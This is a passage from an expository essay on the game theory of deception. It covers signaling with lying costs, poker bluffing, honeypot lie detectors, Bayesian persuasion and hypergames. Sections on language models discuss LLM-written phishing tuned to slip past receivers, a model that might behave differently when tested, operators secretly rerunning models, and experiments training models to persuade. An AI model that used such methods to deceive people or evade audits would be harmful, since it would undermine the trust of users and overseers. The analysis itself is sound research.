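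Take $k$ between 0 and 1, and $p$ below $\tau$. If no bad seller lied, buyers would trust every claim, and a lie would earn $1-k$, so bad sellers would start lying. If every bad seller lied, the buyer's belief after "good" would be $p$, which is too low for trust, and each lie would lose $k$. So in equilibrium some bad sellers lie and others don't, which means both choices must pay the same. Telling the truth pays 0. If buyers trust the claim with probability $q$, lying pays $q-k$. So

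$$q = k.$$

Buyers must also be willing to go either way, so their belief after "good" must be exactly $\tau$. If bad sellers lie with probability $\lambda$, this means

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\lambda} = \tau, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda = \frac{p(1-\tau)}{(1-p)\tau}.$$

With $p = 0.4$ and $\tau = 2/3$, the lying rate is 1/3, as in the original example. If a good seller would also have to pay $k$ to call its item bad, this equilibrium is the only one, so babbling is no longer possible.

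This equilibrium doesn't require anyone to randomize. Suppose the cost of lying is spread evenly from 0 to 1.5 across bad sellers. Buyers then trust half of all claims, and the third of bad sellers whose cost is below 0.5 lie. Some sellers always lie and others never do, but buyers face the same odds as if every bad seller lied a third of the time.

At a price of 2/3, the buyer gains nothing by listening. Out of 100 sellers, 60 say "good", and their items are worth 40 in total and cost 40. In the earlier example, the buyer gained 10 because the price was only 0.5 per item and the sellers lied less than they could have while still making the sale. At that price $\tau$ is 0.5, so the formula gives a lying rate of 2/3, and the buyer's gain disappears.

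If bad sellers all have the same $k$, they don't profit either, because a lie earns $k$ on average and costs $k$. Good sellers lose because buyers can't recognize them. If a sale is also worth 1 to them, they each earn only $k$ instead of 1.

### What changes the lying rate

The lying rate doesn't depend on $k$. It is set by what makes buyers hesitate, and $k$ has no effect on that. A higher penalty makes buyers more trusting instead, until lying is worthwhile again. With $p = 0.4$ and $\tau = 2/3$, 100 sellers produce the following results on average:

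| Cost of a lie | Lies told | Lies believed | True "good" claims believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 18 | 36 |
| above 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

If a regulator raised the penalty $k$ from 0.1 to 0.9, the number of victims would rise ninefold. Honest sales would also rise ninefold, so the market would be working better despite the additional victims. Once $k$ passes 1, the penalty exceeds the most a seller could gain by lying, so sellers stop lying.

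Lying stops suddenly only because every seller faces the same penalty. If penalties are instead spread evenly from 0 to some maximum $c$, raising $c$ at first raises trust without changing the lying rate, as before. Once $c$ reaches 3, buyers trust every claim. Beyond that point the lying rate is $1/c$, so lying falls gradually as penalties rise.

Bad sellers lie more often when more sellers are good. With $\tau = 2/3$, one bad seller in eight lies when 20% of sellers are good, one in three when 40% are, and three in four when 60% are. The share of "good" claims that are false stays at one-third, because that is the most buyers will tolerate. When $p$ reaches $\tau$, buyers will trust a claim even if every bad seller makes it. So if $k$ is still below 1, every bad seller lies and buyers believe them. This happens in the war game described earlier, where signalers are strong 90% of the time,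 so the weak ones can always pretend to be strong.

Adding honest agents to a population can therefore increase the number of lies, because below the threshold the newcomers provide cover for more of them. In a population of 100, the number of lies rises from 10 when 20 sellers are good to 30 when 60 are good. It peaks at about 33 when $p = 2/3$, then falls because fewer bad sellers are left to lie.

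Stricter buyers do reduce lying. If $\tau$ is 0.9 instead of 2/3, only about 7% of bad sellers lie when $p = 0.4$. But a buyer can't just announce a stricter standard, because its stakes determine the threshold. If it deals with the seller only once, it has no reason to refuse a purchase it expects to be profitable.

### Bluffing

The same reasoning explains bluffing in poker, where one player's gain is the other's loss. For example, a final round of betting might start with 100 in the pot. One player has a strong hand 40% of the time and a weak hand otherwise. If the players show their cards, a strong hand always wins and a weak one always loses. This player can bet 100 or not bet, and the opponent can call a bet or fold.

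Calling risks 100 to win 200, so the opponent should fold if it thinks the probability of a strong hand is above 2/3. This threshold is the same as the buyer's, and the share of strong hands is the same as the share of good sellers, so the player should bluff with a third of its weak hands. A bluff wins 100 if the opponent folds and loses 100 if the opponent calls, so the opponent has to call half the time to keep bluffs from being profitable.

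The bluffs only break even, but they raise what the player wins with strong hands. If the player never bluffed, the opponent would always fold to a bet, so each strong hand would win 100, for an average of 40 per deal. With bluffs, the opponent calls half the bets, so a strong hand wins 150 on average, which comes to 60 per deal. A player with a strong hand benefits from the doubt that bluffs create, whereas good sellers are hurt by the liars around them because they want buyers to believe them.

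A poker lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives a general rule for other bet sizes. If the bet is $S$ times the pot, the player should make $S/(1+S)$ bluffs for each bet with a strong hand, and the opponent should call with probability $1/(1+S)$. As bets get larger, the player therefore bluffs more often and the opponent calls less often. A failed bluff loses more when the bet is larger, just as a higher $k$ increases the penalty for a lie, but the larger bet also makes calling riskier, which is why the bluffing rate rises.

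Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* solves a complete game with a three-card deck. Each player puts in one unit, receives a card, and can then pass or bet one more unit. If the first player passes, the second should bluff with the lowest card by betting a third of the time. A second player facing a bet with the middle card should call a third of the time. The first player may also pass with the highest card to hide its strength. As the bet grows relative to the initial stake, the second player bluffs more often, up to half the time, but stops when the bet reaches twice the stake, because a player who bluffs then risks as much as they can win and is as likely to fail as to succeed.

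Sobel notes that a sender that plays a mixed strategy in the equilibrium of a zero-sum game is normally bluffing. He also describes a military version, by Hendricks and McAfee, in which nobody says anything. An attacker knows which of two fronts is more valuable, and the defender sees only a noisy sign of where the attacker is putting its forces. The attacker wants to concentrate on the more valuable front but wants the defender to guard the other one. In equilibrium, the attacker sometimes sends forces to the less valuable front as a feint.

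In general, then, deception can survive against a receiver that understands the game if four conditions hold:

- The sender knows something the receiver doesn't.
- Their interests conflict at least partly. A bad seller that wanted what the buyer wanted would not try to make the sale.
- There are enough truthful senders for a liar to hide among, because buyers would ignore the word "good" if no good seller used it.
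- The lie costs less than it earns when the receiver believes it.

Cheap talk between pure opponents does not meet the third condition. No sender has a reason to be truthful, so a deceptive sender has nobody to imitate. Poker meets the condition because a player with a strong hand has their own reason to bet.

### Lies that cost more as they grow

The seller can send only two messages, and its lie has a fixed cost. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Navin Kartik adds a cost that grows with the size of the lie to Crawford and Sobel's game. In his main example, a sender of type $t$ that claims to be type $x$ incurs a cost of $k(x-t)^2$.

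In the storage example, let $\rho(t)$ be the need that the sales agent claims when the true need is $t$ and its bias is $b$. Suppose the purchasing agent can work back from each claim to the true need. The sales agent is then tempted to make the claim that goes with a slightly higher need. Raising the order by a small amount $\varepsilon$ is worth $2b\varepsilon$ to it. That requires raising the claim by $\rho'(t)\varepsilon$, which costs $2k(\rho(t)-t)\rho'(t)\varepsilon$. The temptation disappears only if the two are equal, so

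$$\rho'(t) = \frac{b}{k\,(\rho(t)-t)}.$$

The lowest sender tells the truth. Exaggeration grows quickly for senders above the lowest and then levels off just below $b/k$. With $b = 0.12$ and $k = 1$, a sender at 0.5 claims about 0.62, and the receiver correctly takes this to mean 0.5.

This can't continue all the way up, because claims have an upper limit. In the example, senders above about 0.83 all claim to be at 1, and the receiver orders 0.92 for all of them. Kartik proves that no equilibrium reveals every state if claims have an upper limit and the sender always loses least by telling the truth. In a related model by Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, claims have no upper limit, and full revelation is possible as long as the sender loses something by lying, however little.

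So almost every sender lies, but hardly any deceive by Sobel's test, since the receiver learns the exact truth from senders below 0.83. The fourth condition fails for those senders because they would lose at least as much as they gained by passing for someone else. Only senders above 0.83 are hard to tell apart.

The receiver's average loss in the example is about 0.0004, compared with 0.035 in the best equilibrium without lying costs. The sender's average loss also falls, from 0.050 to about 0.027, even though the second figure includes 0.012 for the cost of exaggerating.

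A very small cost of lying restores less information. As $k$ approaches zero, almost every sender makes the highest claim. If senders can word that claim in several ways, their wording can still separate them into the rough categories of cheap talk. Even a modest cost can help when the bias is too large for cheap talk to be informative. At a bias of 0.3, cheap talk conveys no information, but in the equilibria that Kartik studies, some gets through whenever $k$ is above 0.05.

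Lying costs also affect whether the receiver should ask the sender for information or let the sender decide. With $b = 0.12$, delegating gives the receiver a loss of 0.0144, which is smaller than the loss from listening to cheap talk but much larger than the loss from listening to a sender with $k = 1$. Kartik's numerical results suggest that once $k$ reaches 1/4, asking is better than delegating at every level of bias.

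Kartik shows that a few credulous receivers can have the same effect as a lying cost such as a fine or a bad conscience. If a purchasing agent might take the claim literally, a wildly inflated figure could lead it to order more than even the sales agent wants. When a fraction $q$ of receivers are credulous, the sender behaves as though it faced a lying cost with $k = q/(1-q)$, except that the claim with the lowest lying cost is now $t+b$, the one that would get the sender its ideal order from a credulous receiver. These claims deceive the credulous receivers, but the experienced ones learn a lot from them.

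### Adding a lie detector

A sender may also unintentionally reveal that it is lying. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) adds a detector to a game in which the choice of message does not directly affect payoffs. The detector raises an alarm with probability $\beta$ if the message is false and $\alpha$ if it is true. The receiver sees both the message and whether there was an alarm.

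The application is network defense. A defender runs some real systems and some honeypots, decoy machines that no legitimate user touches. Real systems are normally busy and honeypots are normally idle, but the defender can simulate activity on a honeypot or hide it on a real system. An attacker wants to attack real systems and avoid honeypots, and the defender wants the opposite. The attacker may notice signs of fakery, such as mouse movements that don't look human.

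Pawlick and colleagues work through an example with a detector that has $\beta = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.3$. If fewer than 19% of the machines are honeypots, the attacker attacks every machine regardless of alarms. If more than 67% are, it always withdraws. In between, both sides randomize. With 28% honeypots, for example, the defender makes 53% of the honeypots look busy and 9% of the real systems look idle. The attacker trusts a machine's appearance when there is no alarm, but when there is one, it acts as if the appearance were false 83% of the time.

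Two detectors with the same gap between their true-alarm and false-alarm rates can lead to different shares of truthful messages. Suppose the receiver gains equally from a correct guess in either state. In the middle range, the truthful share is $\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$ for a detector with $\beta > 1-\alpha$, which Pawlick and colleagues call aggressive. With the rates above, that is 75%. A conservative detector with $\beta = 0.7$ and $\alpha = 0.1$ has the same gap, but the truthful share is only 25%.

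The reason is that this sender always wants the receiver to guess wrong. When it tells the truth, a false alarm helps it, because the receiver may then disbelieve the message. A detector with many false alarms therefore makes telling the truth more attractive. The extra honesty doesn't help the receiver, which does equally well with the two detectors in the paper's numerical results. For a given gap between the rates, the receiver does best when the detector misses lies as often as it flags truths.

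A better detector can help the deceiver, which here is a defender disguising honeypots as real machines. When 10% of the machines are honeypots, an attacker with a poor detector ignores its readings and attacks everything. An attacker with a good detector sometimes withdraws because of its readings, and some of the machines it leaves alone are real. The defender prefers the attacker to have the better detector because it loses much more from an attack on a real machine than from a honeypot that attracts no one.

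Sellers are different because a good seller wants the buyer to recognize that it is good, so a false alarm hurts it. Suppose buyers in the original example ($p = 0.4$, $\tau = 2/3$) get the detector with $\beta = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.3$, and a lie costs 0.5. Buyers now trust every claim that raises no alarm and 44% of those that do. A lie therefore succeeds 50% of the time, just enough to cover its cost. A lie is three times as likely as a true claim to set off the alarm, so a third as many liars are enough to make buyers indifferent between trusting and rejecting a claim that raises an alarm. The lying rate therefore falls from 1/3 to 1/9.

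If a lie costs less than 0.1, the same detector leads every bad seller to lie. Buyers reject all claims that raise an alarm and trust the rest, so a lie succeeds 10% of the time, which is worth more than it costs. From 100 sellers, buyers get 28 good items and 6 bad ones, compared with fewer than 4 good and fewer than 2 bad without the detector. Buyers are better off even though lying triples and more lies succeed, because they can now trade with most of the good sellers. The lying rate alone is therefore a poor measure of how well a detector works.

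### When a language model writes the message

In all these models, the sender picks from a short list of messages or reports a number. But the wording, tone and small details of a phishing email all affect whether the reader believes it and reveals a password or sends money. *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (2025) argues that finite message lists and fixed best responses can't capture this variety. *LLM-Stackelberg Games* (Zhu, 2025) proposes a model in which both sides reason through prompts to a language model, and applies it to phishing aimed at a particular person.

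In *LLM Semantic Signaling Game and Mechanism Design*, Zhu (2026) changes what the sender chooses in the signaling game. The sender picks a *semantic control*, such as an instruction about how a message should read, and a language model writes the message. The model's output is random, so the same control can produce many different messages. The receiver scores the text on the linguistic features it notices and decides whether the message is more likely to be benign or deceptive.

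Receivers differ in what they notice. Zhu treats this awareness as the receiver's type, so the receiver has a type as well as the sender. A receiver that doesn't perceive a feature can't use it as evidence, however carefully it reasons. Zhu calls this *systematic blindness*, and it differs from not knowing the sender's strategy. The buyer in the seller game has neither limitation, because it knows how often sellers lie and hears every word they say.

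We can estimate how often a receiver errs by treating the total score as roughly normal, or bell-shaped. Suppose phishing emails differ from ordinary ones in four independent features, each of which shifts by one standard deviation. If the two kinds of email are equally common and both errors are equally bad, a receiver that notices all four features misjudges about 16% of the emails, one that notices a single feature misjudges about 31%, and one that notices none can only guess. In the terms of the previous model, each receiver has a detector with its own true and false alarm rates.

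Those rates also depend on the sender. In Pawlick and colleagues' game, the detector's quality is fixed, and the sender chooses only how often to lie. A sender that uses a language model can also ask it for text that lacks the features receivers look for. Training receivers to notice bad grammar, for example, will help little against a model that writes well.

Zhu studies several remedies: changing what receivers notice, penalizing deceptive controls, and changing the mix of receivers so that every type of sender prefers a benign control. In simulations of the model, both greater awareness and penalties reduced successful phishing, but this doesn't establish how real attackers would respond. The seller game also gives a reason for caution about penalties. If receivers know that deceptive messages are penalized more heavily, they may become more trusting, so a penalty too small to stop the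 attacks could make more of them succeed.

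## What does a sender gain by committing to a reporting rule?

In the models so far, the sender learns the state and then chooses its message, so the receiver has to consider what a sender with that knowledge would want to say. Now suppose the sender picks a reporting rule before it learns the state and can't depart from it afterwards. The rule, or *signaling scheme*, gives the probability of each message in each state, and the receiver knows it. Kamenica and Gentzkow worked out how much a sender can gain this way in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011).

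### The prosecutor and the judge

In their main example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers the two errors equally bad, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. With no further evidence, the judge acquits everyone. If an investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30%.

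The prosecutor can do better with a less accurate investigation. He decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, and the law requires him to report the full result. His best investigation always incriminates a guilty defendant and incriminates an innocent one with probability 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. After an incriminating result, the judge believes the defendant is guilty with probability exactly 0.5, which is enough for her to convict. She therefore convicts all 60, even though she knows that 70 of the 100 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

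The judge gains nothing from the investigation. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right in 70 cases. With the investigation, she rightly convicts 30 defendants and rightly acquits 40, so she is also right in 70 cases.

The prosecutor faces the same limit as the seller in the first example: the judge's posteriors must average to her prior. In symbols,

$$\sum_m P(m)\,\mu(\theta \mid m) = P(\theta).$$

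Here, 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. A conviction needs a belief of at least 0.5, so at most 0.3/0.5, or 60%, of cases can end in one, and the other 40% must leave the judge certain of innocence. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that Bayes' rule imposes no other limit. For any set of posteriors that averages to the prior, some signaling scheme produces it, and rearranging Bayes' rule gives the scheme:

$$\sigma(m \mid \theta) = \frac{\mu(\theta \mid m)\,P(m)}{P(\theta)}.$$

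For an incriminating result and an innocent defendant, this is 0.5 × 0.6/0.7 = 3/7.

### Finding the best rule on a graph

If a conviction is worth 1 to the prosecutor, the graph of the prosecutor's payoff against the probability the judge assigns to guilt is a single step. The payoff is 0 when the probability is below 0.5 and 1 when it is 0.5 or higher.

An investigation splits the prior into several possible beliefs, each of which is a point on this graph. If there are two, the prosecutor's average payoff is the height of the straight line between them at the prior. At the prior of 0.3, the line from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1) has a height of 0.6, and no other choice of points gives a higher payoff. The best payoffs for all priors form the lowest concave curve that never drops below the step. This curve rises in a straight line from 0 to the top of the step and is flat after that. Drawing it is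 called *concavification*. The curve's height at the prior is the highest average payoff the sender can get, and the gap between the curve and the original graph is the gain from persuasion. Above 0.5 there is no gap, because the judge would convict anyway.

The sender does best to reveal nothing if the original graph is concave and everything if it is convex. The graph in the storage example is convex, so a sales agent that could commit would choose complete honesty, which it can't credibly promise in cheap talk. Commitment therefore doesn't always help a sender mislead. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that a sender never gains more from communicating without commitment than with it.

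### A seller bound by its own rule

The seller whose items are good with probability 0.4 can now commit to a rule, and its buyers need a probability of at least 2/3. The step is now at 2/3, so the line from zero to the top of the step has a height of 0.4/(2/3) = 0.6 at the prior. The seller's best rule is to call all the good items and a third of the bad ones "good".

| Situation | Share of bad items called "good" | Items sold out of 100 |
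|---|---|---|
| No commitment, lying is free | all | 0 |
| No commitment, a lie costs 0.5 | 1/3 | 30 |
| Commitment to full honesty | none | 40 |
| Commitment to the best rule | 1/3 | 60 |

A committed seller lies at the same rate as one who loses 0.5 per lie, but makes twice as many sales. The committed seller can't exploit the buyer's trust by lying more often, so the buyer can accept every claim instead of only half. Babbling also disappears, because the rule fixes what each message means. At a price of 2/3, the buyer still gains nothing on average.

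A buyer at exactly 2/3 is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that it does what the sender prefers. The seller would do almost as well without this assumption. If it lied about 30% of its bad items, the buyer's belief after "good" would be 0.69, so the buyer would strictly prefer to buy, and the seller would sell 58 items. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin prove in *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (2024) that in finite models the sender's equilibrium payoff is unique if every action that is best for the receiver at some belief is the only best action at some belief. Almost all finite games satisfy this condition.

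### Is it deception if the rule is public?

If the rule leads the seller to call a bad item "good", this is a lie and a deception for the same reasons as before, under both Sobel's definition and that of Fallis and Lewis (2019). Sobel's test requires an available alternative. The seller could have chosen an honest rule, so binding itself to a dishonest one seems a poor excuse, even if it had no alternative once the rule had selected "good".

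Those who think deception requires a mistaken receiver have a stronger case here than in an ordinary equilibrium, because the seller has announced the lying rate and the buyer doesn't have to work it out. But Sobel's reply still applies, because the buyer can't tell from the announced rate whether this item is bad.

The prosecutor is a harder case, although the mathematics is the same. He doesn't know who is innocent, and he truthfully reports every result. His message is not deceptive by Sobel's test, because "The test incriminated the defendant" is not a lie and he had no other result to report. It is deceptive by Fallis and Lewis's definition, because the judge's probability that an innocent defendant is innocent falls from 0.7 to 0.5, as the prosecutor planned. It also seems to be deceptive by Ward and colleagues' definition, because the prosecutor intends the conviction, the judge acts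 as though the defendant were guilty, and the prosecutor need not believe that the defendant is guilty.

Researchers who apply the theory to language models have not agreed on terms either. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, describe language models that influence decisions by revealing information strategically "without resorting to deception". Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, also start from Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, but they count it as lying when a professor's letter describes a weak student as strong.

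### Can an AI agent bind itself?

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples, commitment usually comes from outside the sender. American law requires prosecutors to disclose evidence that favors the accused. Leading medical journals reject a clinical trial unless the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. A software maker that offers a free trial lets users see the results for themselves. AI advisors mostly have nothing similar. They usually write after seeing the relevant facts and can't bind themselves to a policy that someone else has verified. Hasani Balyani and colleagues chose cheap talk for their benchmark for this reason.

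Software could in principle commit to a reporting rule more credibly than people can. Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, point out that the usual commitment assumption combines three things: the receiver knows how the sender gathers information, the sender discloses everything it finds, and the sender can't fabricate results. Published code can show how the sender gathers and reports information, as long as the receiver can verify that this code produced the message. If the code is a short program that draws a random number and reports accordingly, anyone can see the signaling scheme by reading it.

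A fixed prompt is weaker evidence of commitment, because telling a language model to call a third of bad items "good" doesn't guarantee that it will. In Hasani Balyani and colleagues' experiment, models kept adding their bias to the state even when the prompt stressed honesty. To check the rule, a receiver would have to run the same model with the same prompt many times and count how often it sent each message, and the count would be misleading if the model behaved differently in tests.

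Even then, the operator might rerun the model until it gives the answer the operator wants. If each run calls a bad item "good" a third of the time, and the operator secretly runs it twice and forwards the better answer, 5/9 of bad items get the label. A buyer that knew this would put the chance that an item labeled "good" is actually good at only 0.55, and wouldn't buy. But the seller can allow for the second run in advance by having each run mislabel only about 18% of bad items. Two runs together then mislabel a third, and the seller is back to 60 sales.

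Arieli and Stewart prove a much more general version. The sender privately chooses which tests to run, and the receiver doesn't know how many the sender can run. The sender can hide results but can't forge them. It can get the full-commitment payoff in some equilibrium if two conditions hold. The sender must always be able to run at least one test, and the receiver must have some response to unexpected disclosures that leaves the sender no better off than following its strategy. The second condition always holds if the sender cares only about the receiver's action, as the seller does. So a digital signature proving which model and prompt produced an output might be enough to achieve this payoff, even if the operator hides the other outputs.

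Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, are less optimistic. Their sender publicly commits to one test, whose result everyone sees, but it may run more in secret. In their example, the receiver switches from action 0 to action 2 when its probability of the good state passes 1/3, and to action 3 when it passes 2/3. The sender's payoff equals the action. Suppose the public test leaves the receiver at 1/2, so that it takes action 2. The sender could then secretly run a conclusive test and show the result only if it is good, which would raise the action to 3. A receiver that expects this lowers its probability of the good state when it sees no second result. Dai and colleagues show that this temptation can keep the sender below its commitment payoff if the receiver is unsure enough about how many secret tests are possible. Their result uses a stricter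 equilibrium concept than Arieli and Stewart's main result.

The seller doesn't face this temptation. A buyer that hears "good" already buys, and a buyer that has seen proof that the item is bad won't change its mind. The problem also disappears if the receiver knows exactly how many extra tests the sender can run, because the sender can use them all on uninformative tests and show every result. A verifiable cap on an operator's model calls would let the operator do the same.

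An auditor with access to an agent's logs may see how often it sends each message but be unable to check each message against the facts. Lin and Liu (2021), in *Credible Persuasion*, call a policy credible if the sender can't profit by tampering with its messages in a way that leaves their overall frequencies unchanged. A seller that earns the same from every sale meets this condition, because 60 "good" labels sell 60 items whichever items carry them. A seller that would rather keep its good items doesn't, because it would gain by moving the labels to bad ones. Sellers in the market for lemons have this preference, and Lin and Liu find that they can't credibly disclose any useful information. An auditor could catch the switch by inspecting some of the items.

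### A rule that holds only some of the time

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) studies a sender that announces a reporting rule but follows it only with probability $\chi$. Otherwise it sees the state and sends whatever message it likes, and the receiver can't tell which has happened. For an AI agent, $\chi$ could be the probability that a message comes from the published system rather than an altered copy.

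Take the seller again, with no penalty for lying. Whenever it escapes the rule, it says "good". To keep the overall lying rate at 1/3, its published rule must mislabel a smaller share of bad items:

$$q = 1 - \frac{2}{3\chi}.$$

| Probability that the rule holds | Share of bad items the published rule calls "good" | Share actually called "good" | Items sold out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 60 |
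| 0.9 | 26% | 33% | 60 |
| 0.8 | 17% | 33% | 60 |
| 2/3 | 0% | 33% | 60 |
| 0.6 | 0% | 40% | 0 |

The seller loses nothing as long as $\chi$ is at least 2/3, because it can make up for its secret lies by publishing a more honest rule. Below 2/3, even a perfectly honest rule isn't enough, and sales drop from 60 to zero. Lipnowski and colleagues show that whenever a sender can benefit from persuasion, such a sudden collapse occurs for some prior and some level of credibility. A small drop in a safeguard's reliability can therefore destroy all trust in an agent's reports.

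The buyer's payoff is the same in every row of the table, but in other games a weaker commitment helps the receiver. In Lipnowski and colleagues' example, a government wants a firm to invest and has its central bank report on the economy. If the bank always follows the announced rule, the government chooses a vague report, and the firm's expected profit is 1/4, the same as with no report. If the bank follows the rule only two-thirds of the time, the government chooses a fully revealing report, and the firm's expected profit rises to 1/3.

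### What happens when language models persuade each other

Four studies have applied this theory to language models, and in all of them the receiver was another language model. None used a receiver that calculates by Bayes' rule, and people took part only to judge the models' conversations or messages. The studies differ mainly in what the receiver knows about the sender's rule.

In Cheng and You's experiments, the sender tries to move the receiver, Llama-3.1-8B, toward supporting a claim on a seven-point scale. The 475 claims come from debate websites and similar sources. DeepSeek-R1 was the most persuasive of seven senders, with an average gain of 0.23 points from one message and 1.27 over three rounds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 0.14 and 1.04. Cheng and You also trained a small Llama model by reinforcement learning, which raised its three-round gain from 0.21 to 0.38. The training carried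 over to receivers the model had not practiced on.

This is closer to cheap talk than to Bayesian persuasion, because the sender never commits to a rule. The results also fit poorly with a Bayesian receiver. Suppose such a receiver had an accurate prior and always chose the point on the scale nearest to its expected score. Its expected scores after reading the messages would have to average to its prior expectation, so only rounding could shift its average position, and by at most one point. DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama by more than one point. The size of the shift also depended heavily on the receiving model. One message from DeepSeek-R1 moved Mistral-7B by 1.48 points. Cheng and You had 45 people check 149 conversations, and these raters generally found Llama's shifts reasonable in direction and size, but nobody tested whether the same messages would persuade the raters.

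In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the sender states its rule inside the message. A car seller might tell the buyer to assume that, if the car is bad, the seller has an 80% chance of lying about it. One version of the method then walks the receiver through the calculation, and another makes the same argument in everyday language. DeepSeek-V3.1 played the sender in 1,000 scenarios where it knew the priors and payoffs. It persuaded receivers briefed on Bayesian persuasion 98% of the time with the calculation and 85% with everyday language. A simple appeal worked 21% of the time and a more rhetorical one 38%.

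But the stated odds are also cheap talk. If a seller that always says "good" announced a lying rate of 1/3, a buyer that believed it would pay about 67 for 100 items worth 40. He and colleagues conclude that the appearance of authority probably accounts for more of the effect than correct Bayesian reasoning. In a separate test with DeepSeek-V3.2 on both sides, briefed receivers accepted 80% of offers with correct calculations, 56% with wrong ones and 75% with calculations irrelevant to the decision. In a blind comparison, 25 AI researchers preferred the Bayesian messages 63% of the time.

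Li and colleagues come closer to real commitment by copying the sender's writing instructions into the receiver's prompt. An algorithm then searches for better instructions for each side in turn. They tested a version of the courtroom game, a game about police patrols, and a game in which a professor recommends students to an employer. In the professor's game, a third of the students are strong. The employer gains 1 by hiring a strong student and loses 1 by hiring a weak one, while the professor gains 1 from every hire. In theory, the professor should recommend all the strong students and half the weak ones. In 20 runs of each game, with messages limited to two options, the models learned a mixture of honesty and lying that came close to the theoretical solution.

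The lying rate barely changed when Li and colleagues removed the sender's instructions from the receiver's prompt. In a single encounter it should have changed a lot, because without commitment, employers have no reason to believe a professor who wants every student hired. Li and colleagues suggest that reputation replaces commitment when a sender meets many receivers. The receiver may instead have learned the sender's rule without seeing the instructions, because the algorithm kept adapting each side to the other.

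A receiver can also commit. The employer could announce that it will ignore any professor who recommends even one weak student. If a professor recommends a share $x$ of weak students and the employer follows the advice, the professor earns $(1+2x)/3$ per student and the employer earns $(1-2x)/3$. If the professor sets the terms, he chooses $x = 1/2$ and the employer earns 0. If the employer sets them, it demands $x = 0$ and each side earns 1/3. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Information Bargaining* that much of the sender's power in the standard model therefore comes from moving first, and only part from knowing more.

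They tested this with language models in 87 settings, and used 62 with known solutions to select the models that reasoned well enough. Of five models, only OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 passed, with answers that correlated with the theory at 0.89 and 0.85 respectively. With 12 runs per setting, o3 earned 0.66 of a possible 0.67 in the basic persuasion game when it always made the proposals. When the two sides took turns proposing, the final proposer averaged 0.49, compared with 0.40 in an equivalent bargaining game without messages.

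Lin and colleagues take these results as support for their theory that turn-taking leads to fair outcomes, but the support is modest. An equal split would give 0.33, and an average of 0.49 with a standard deviation of 0.17 is about what one would see if half the runs ended in an equal split and half in a one-sided deal. They also selected the models for agreeing with textbook solutions, so it is less surprising that the models agreed with a prediction from textbook bargaining theory.

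At $x = 1/2$, the employer loses nothing by carrying out its threat to ignore the professor. But if the professor offers $x = 0.4$, the employer loses about 0.07 per student by ignoring the advice. It then needs some way to commit to its threat, just as the professor needs some way to commit to a reporting rule.

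## What changes when agents disagree about which game they are playing?

In the persuasion example, a buyer wouldn't buy if it knew the operator had run its model twice and forwarded the better answer. A buyer that has never thought of reruns applies Bayes' rule correctly, but to a game without them, so it keeps paying 2/3 per item. Over 100 sellers, it buys 73 items worth 40 in total and pays about 49 for them.

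In most of the models so far, agents can't disagree about which game they are playing, because they all know which states, actions and payoffs are possible, and each knows that the others know. In 1977 the operational researcher Peter Bennett proposed dropping this assumption. In his *hypergames*, each agent plays the game it perceives, called its *perceptual game*, and these games may differ. *HYPANT* (Brumley, 2003) explains that an agent may be wrong about what the others want, what they can do, who is playing, or several of these at once.

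Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025), in *A Survey on Hypergame Theory*, define a hypergame as

$$H = (N, \{G_i\}_{i \in N}), \qquad G_i = (N_i, A_i, R_i).$$

Here $N$ is the set of agents, and $G_i$ is the game as agent $i$ sees it, made up of the agents that $i$ thinks are playing ($N_i$), the combinations of actions it thinks they can take ($A_i$), and its view of how each of them ranks the outcomes ($R_i$). Hypergame analysts traditionally use rankings instead of numerical payoffs because the outcomes of a real conflict are hard to quantify exactly.

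An agent *under-perceives* the game if it leaves out an action or a player, and *over-perceives* it if it includes one that doesn't exist. *Modeling Deception In Information Security As A Hypergame* (Gutierrez, Almeshekah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an administrator who takes a false virus alarm for sabotage by a colleague. An agent that leaves out an action also leaves out every outcome the action could lead to. If one of those outcomes happens, hypergame theorists call it a *strategic surprise*.

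### The Fall of France

Early hypergame studies mostly explained past decisions. The classic example is Bennett and Dando's 1979 analysis of Germany's defeat of France in 1940. Another, *Aristotle's fallacy* (Giesen and Bennett, 1979), studied decisions in the oil shipping business.

General Maurice Gamelin, the French commander, expected the main German attack to come through northern Belgium. According to Intersec (2024), a security magazine, he first planned to send 15 French and British divisions to meet it, then raised the number to 30. These included his best mechanized units and an army that would otherwise have stayed in reserve. The main attack instead crossed the Ardennes forest and broke through at Sedan.

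Gamelin's deployment made sense in the game he thought he was playing, but it put the best French units in the wrong place for the game Germany was playing. A hypergame includes both games, so it can explain the result without assuming that anyone was irrational. Trencsenyi and colleagues compare the French mistake to a missing action, meaning that Germany had an option that didn't appear in the French game.

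Gamelin may instead have known that an attack through the Ardennes was possible but thought it too unlikely to prepare for. He would have deployed his army the same way in either case. The difference matters mainly for how an agent reacts after the surprise.

### Rock-paper-scissors without Scissors

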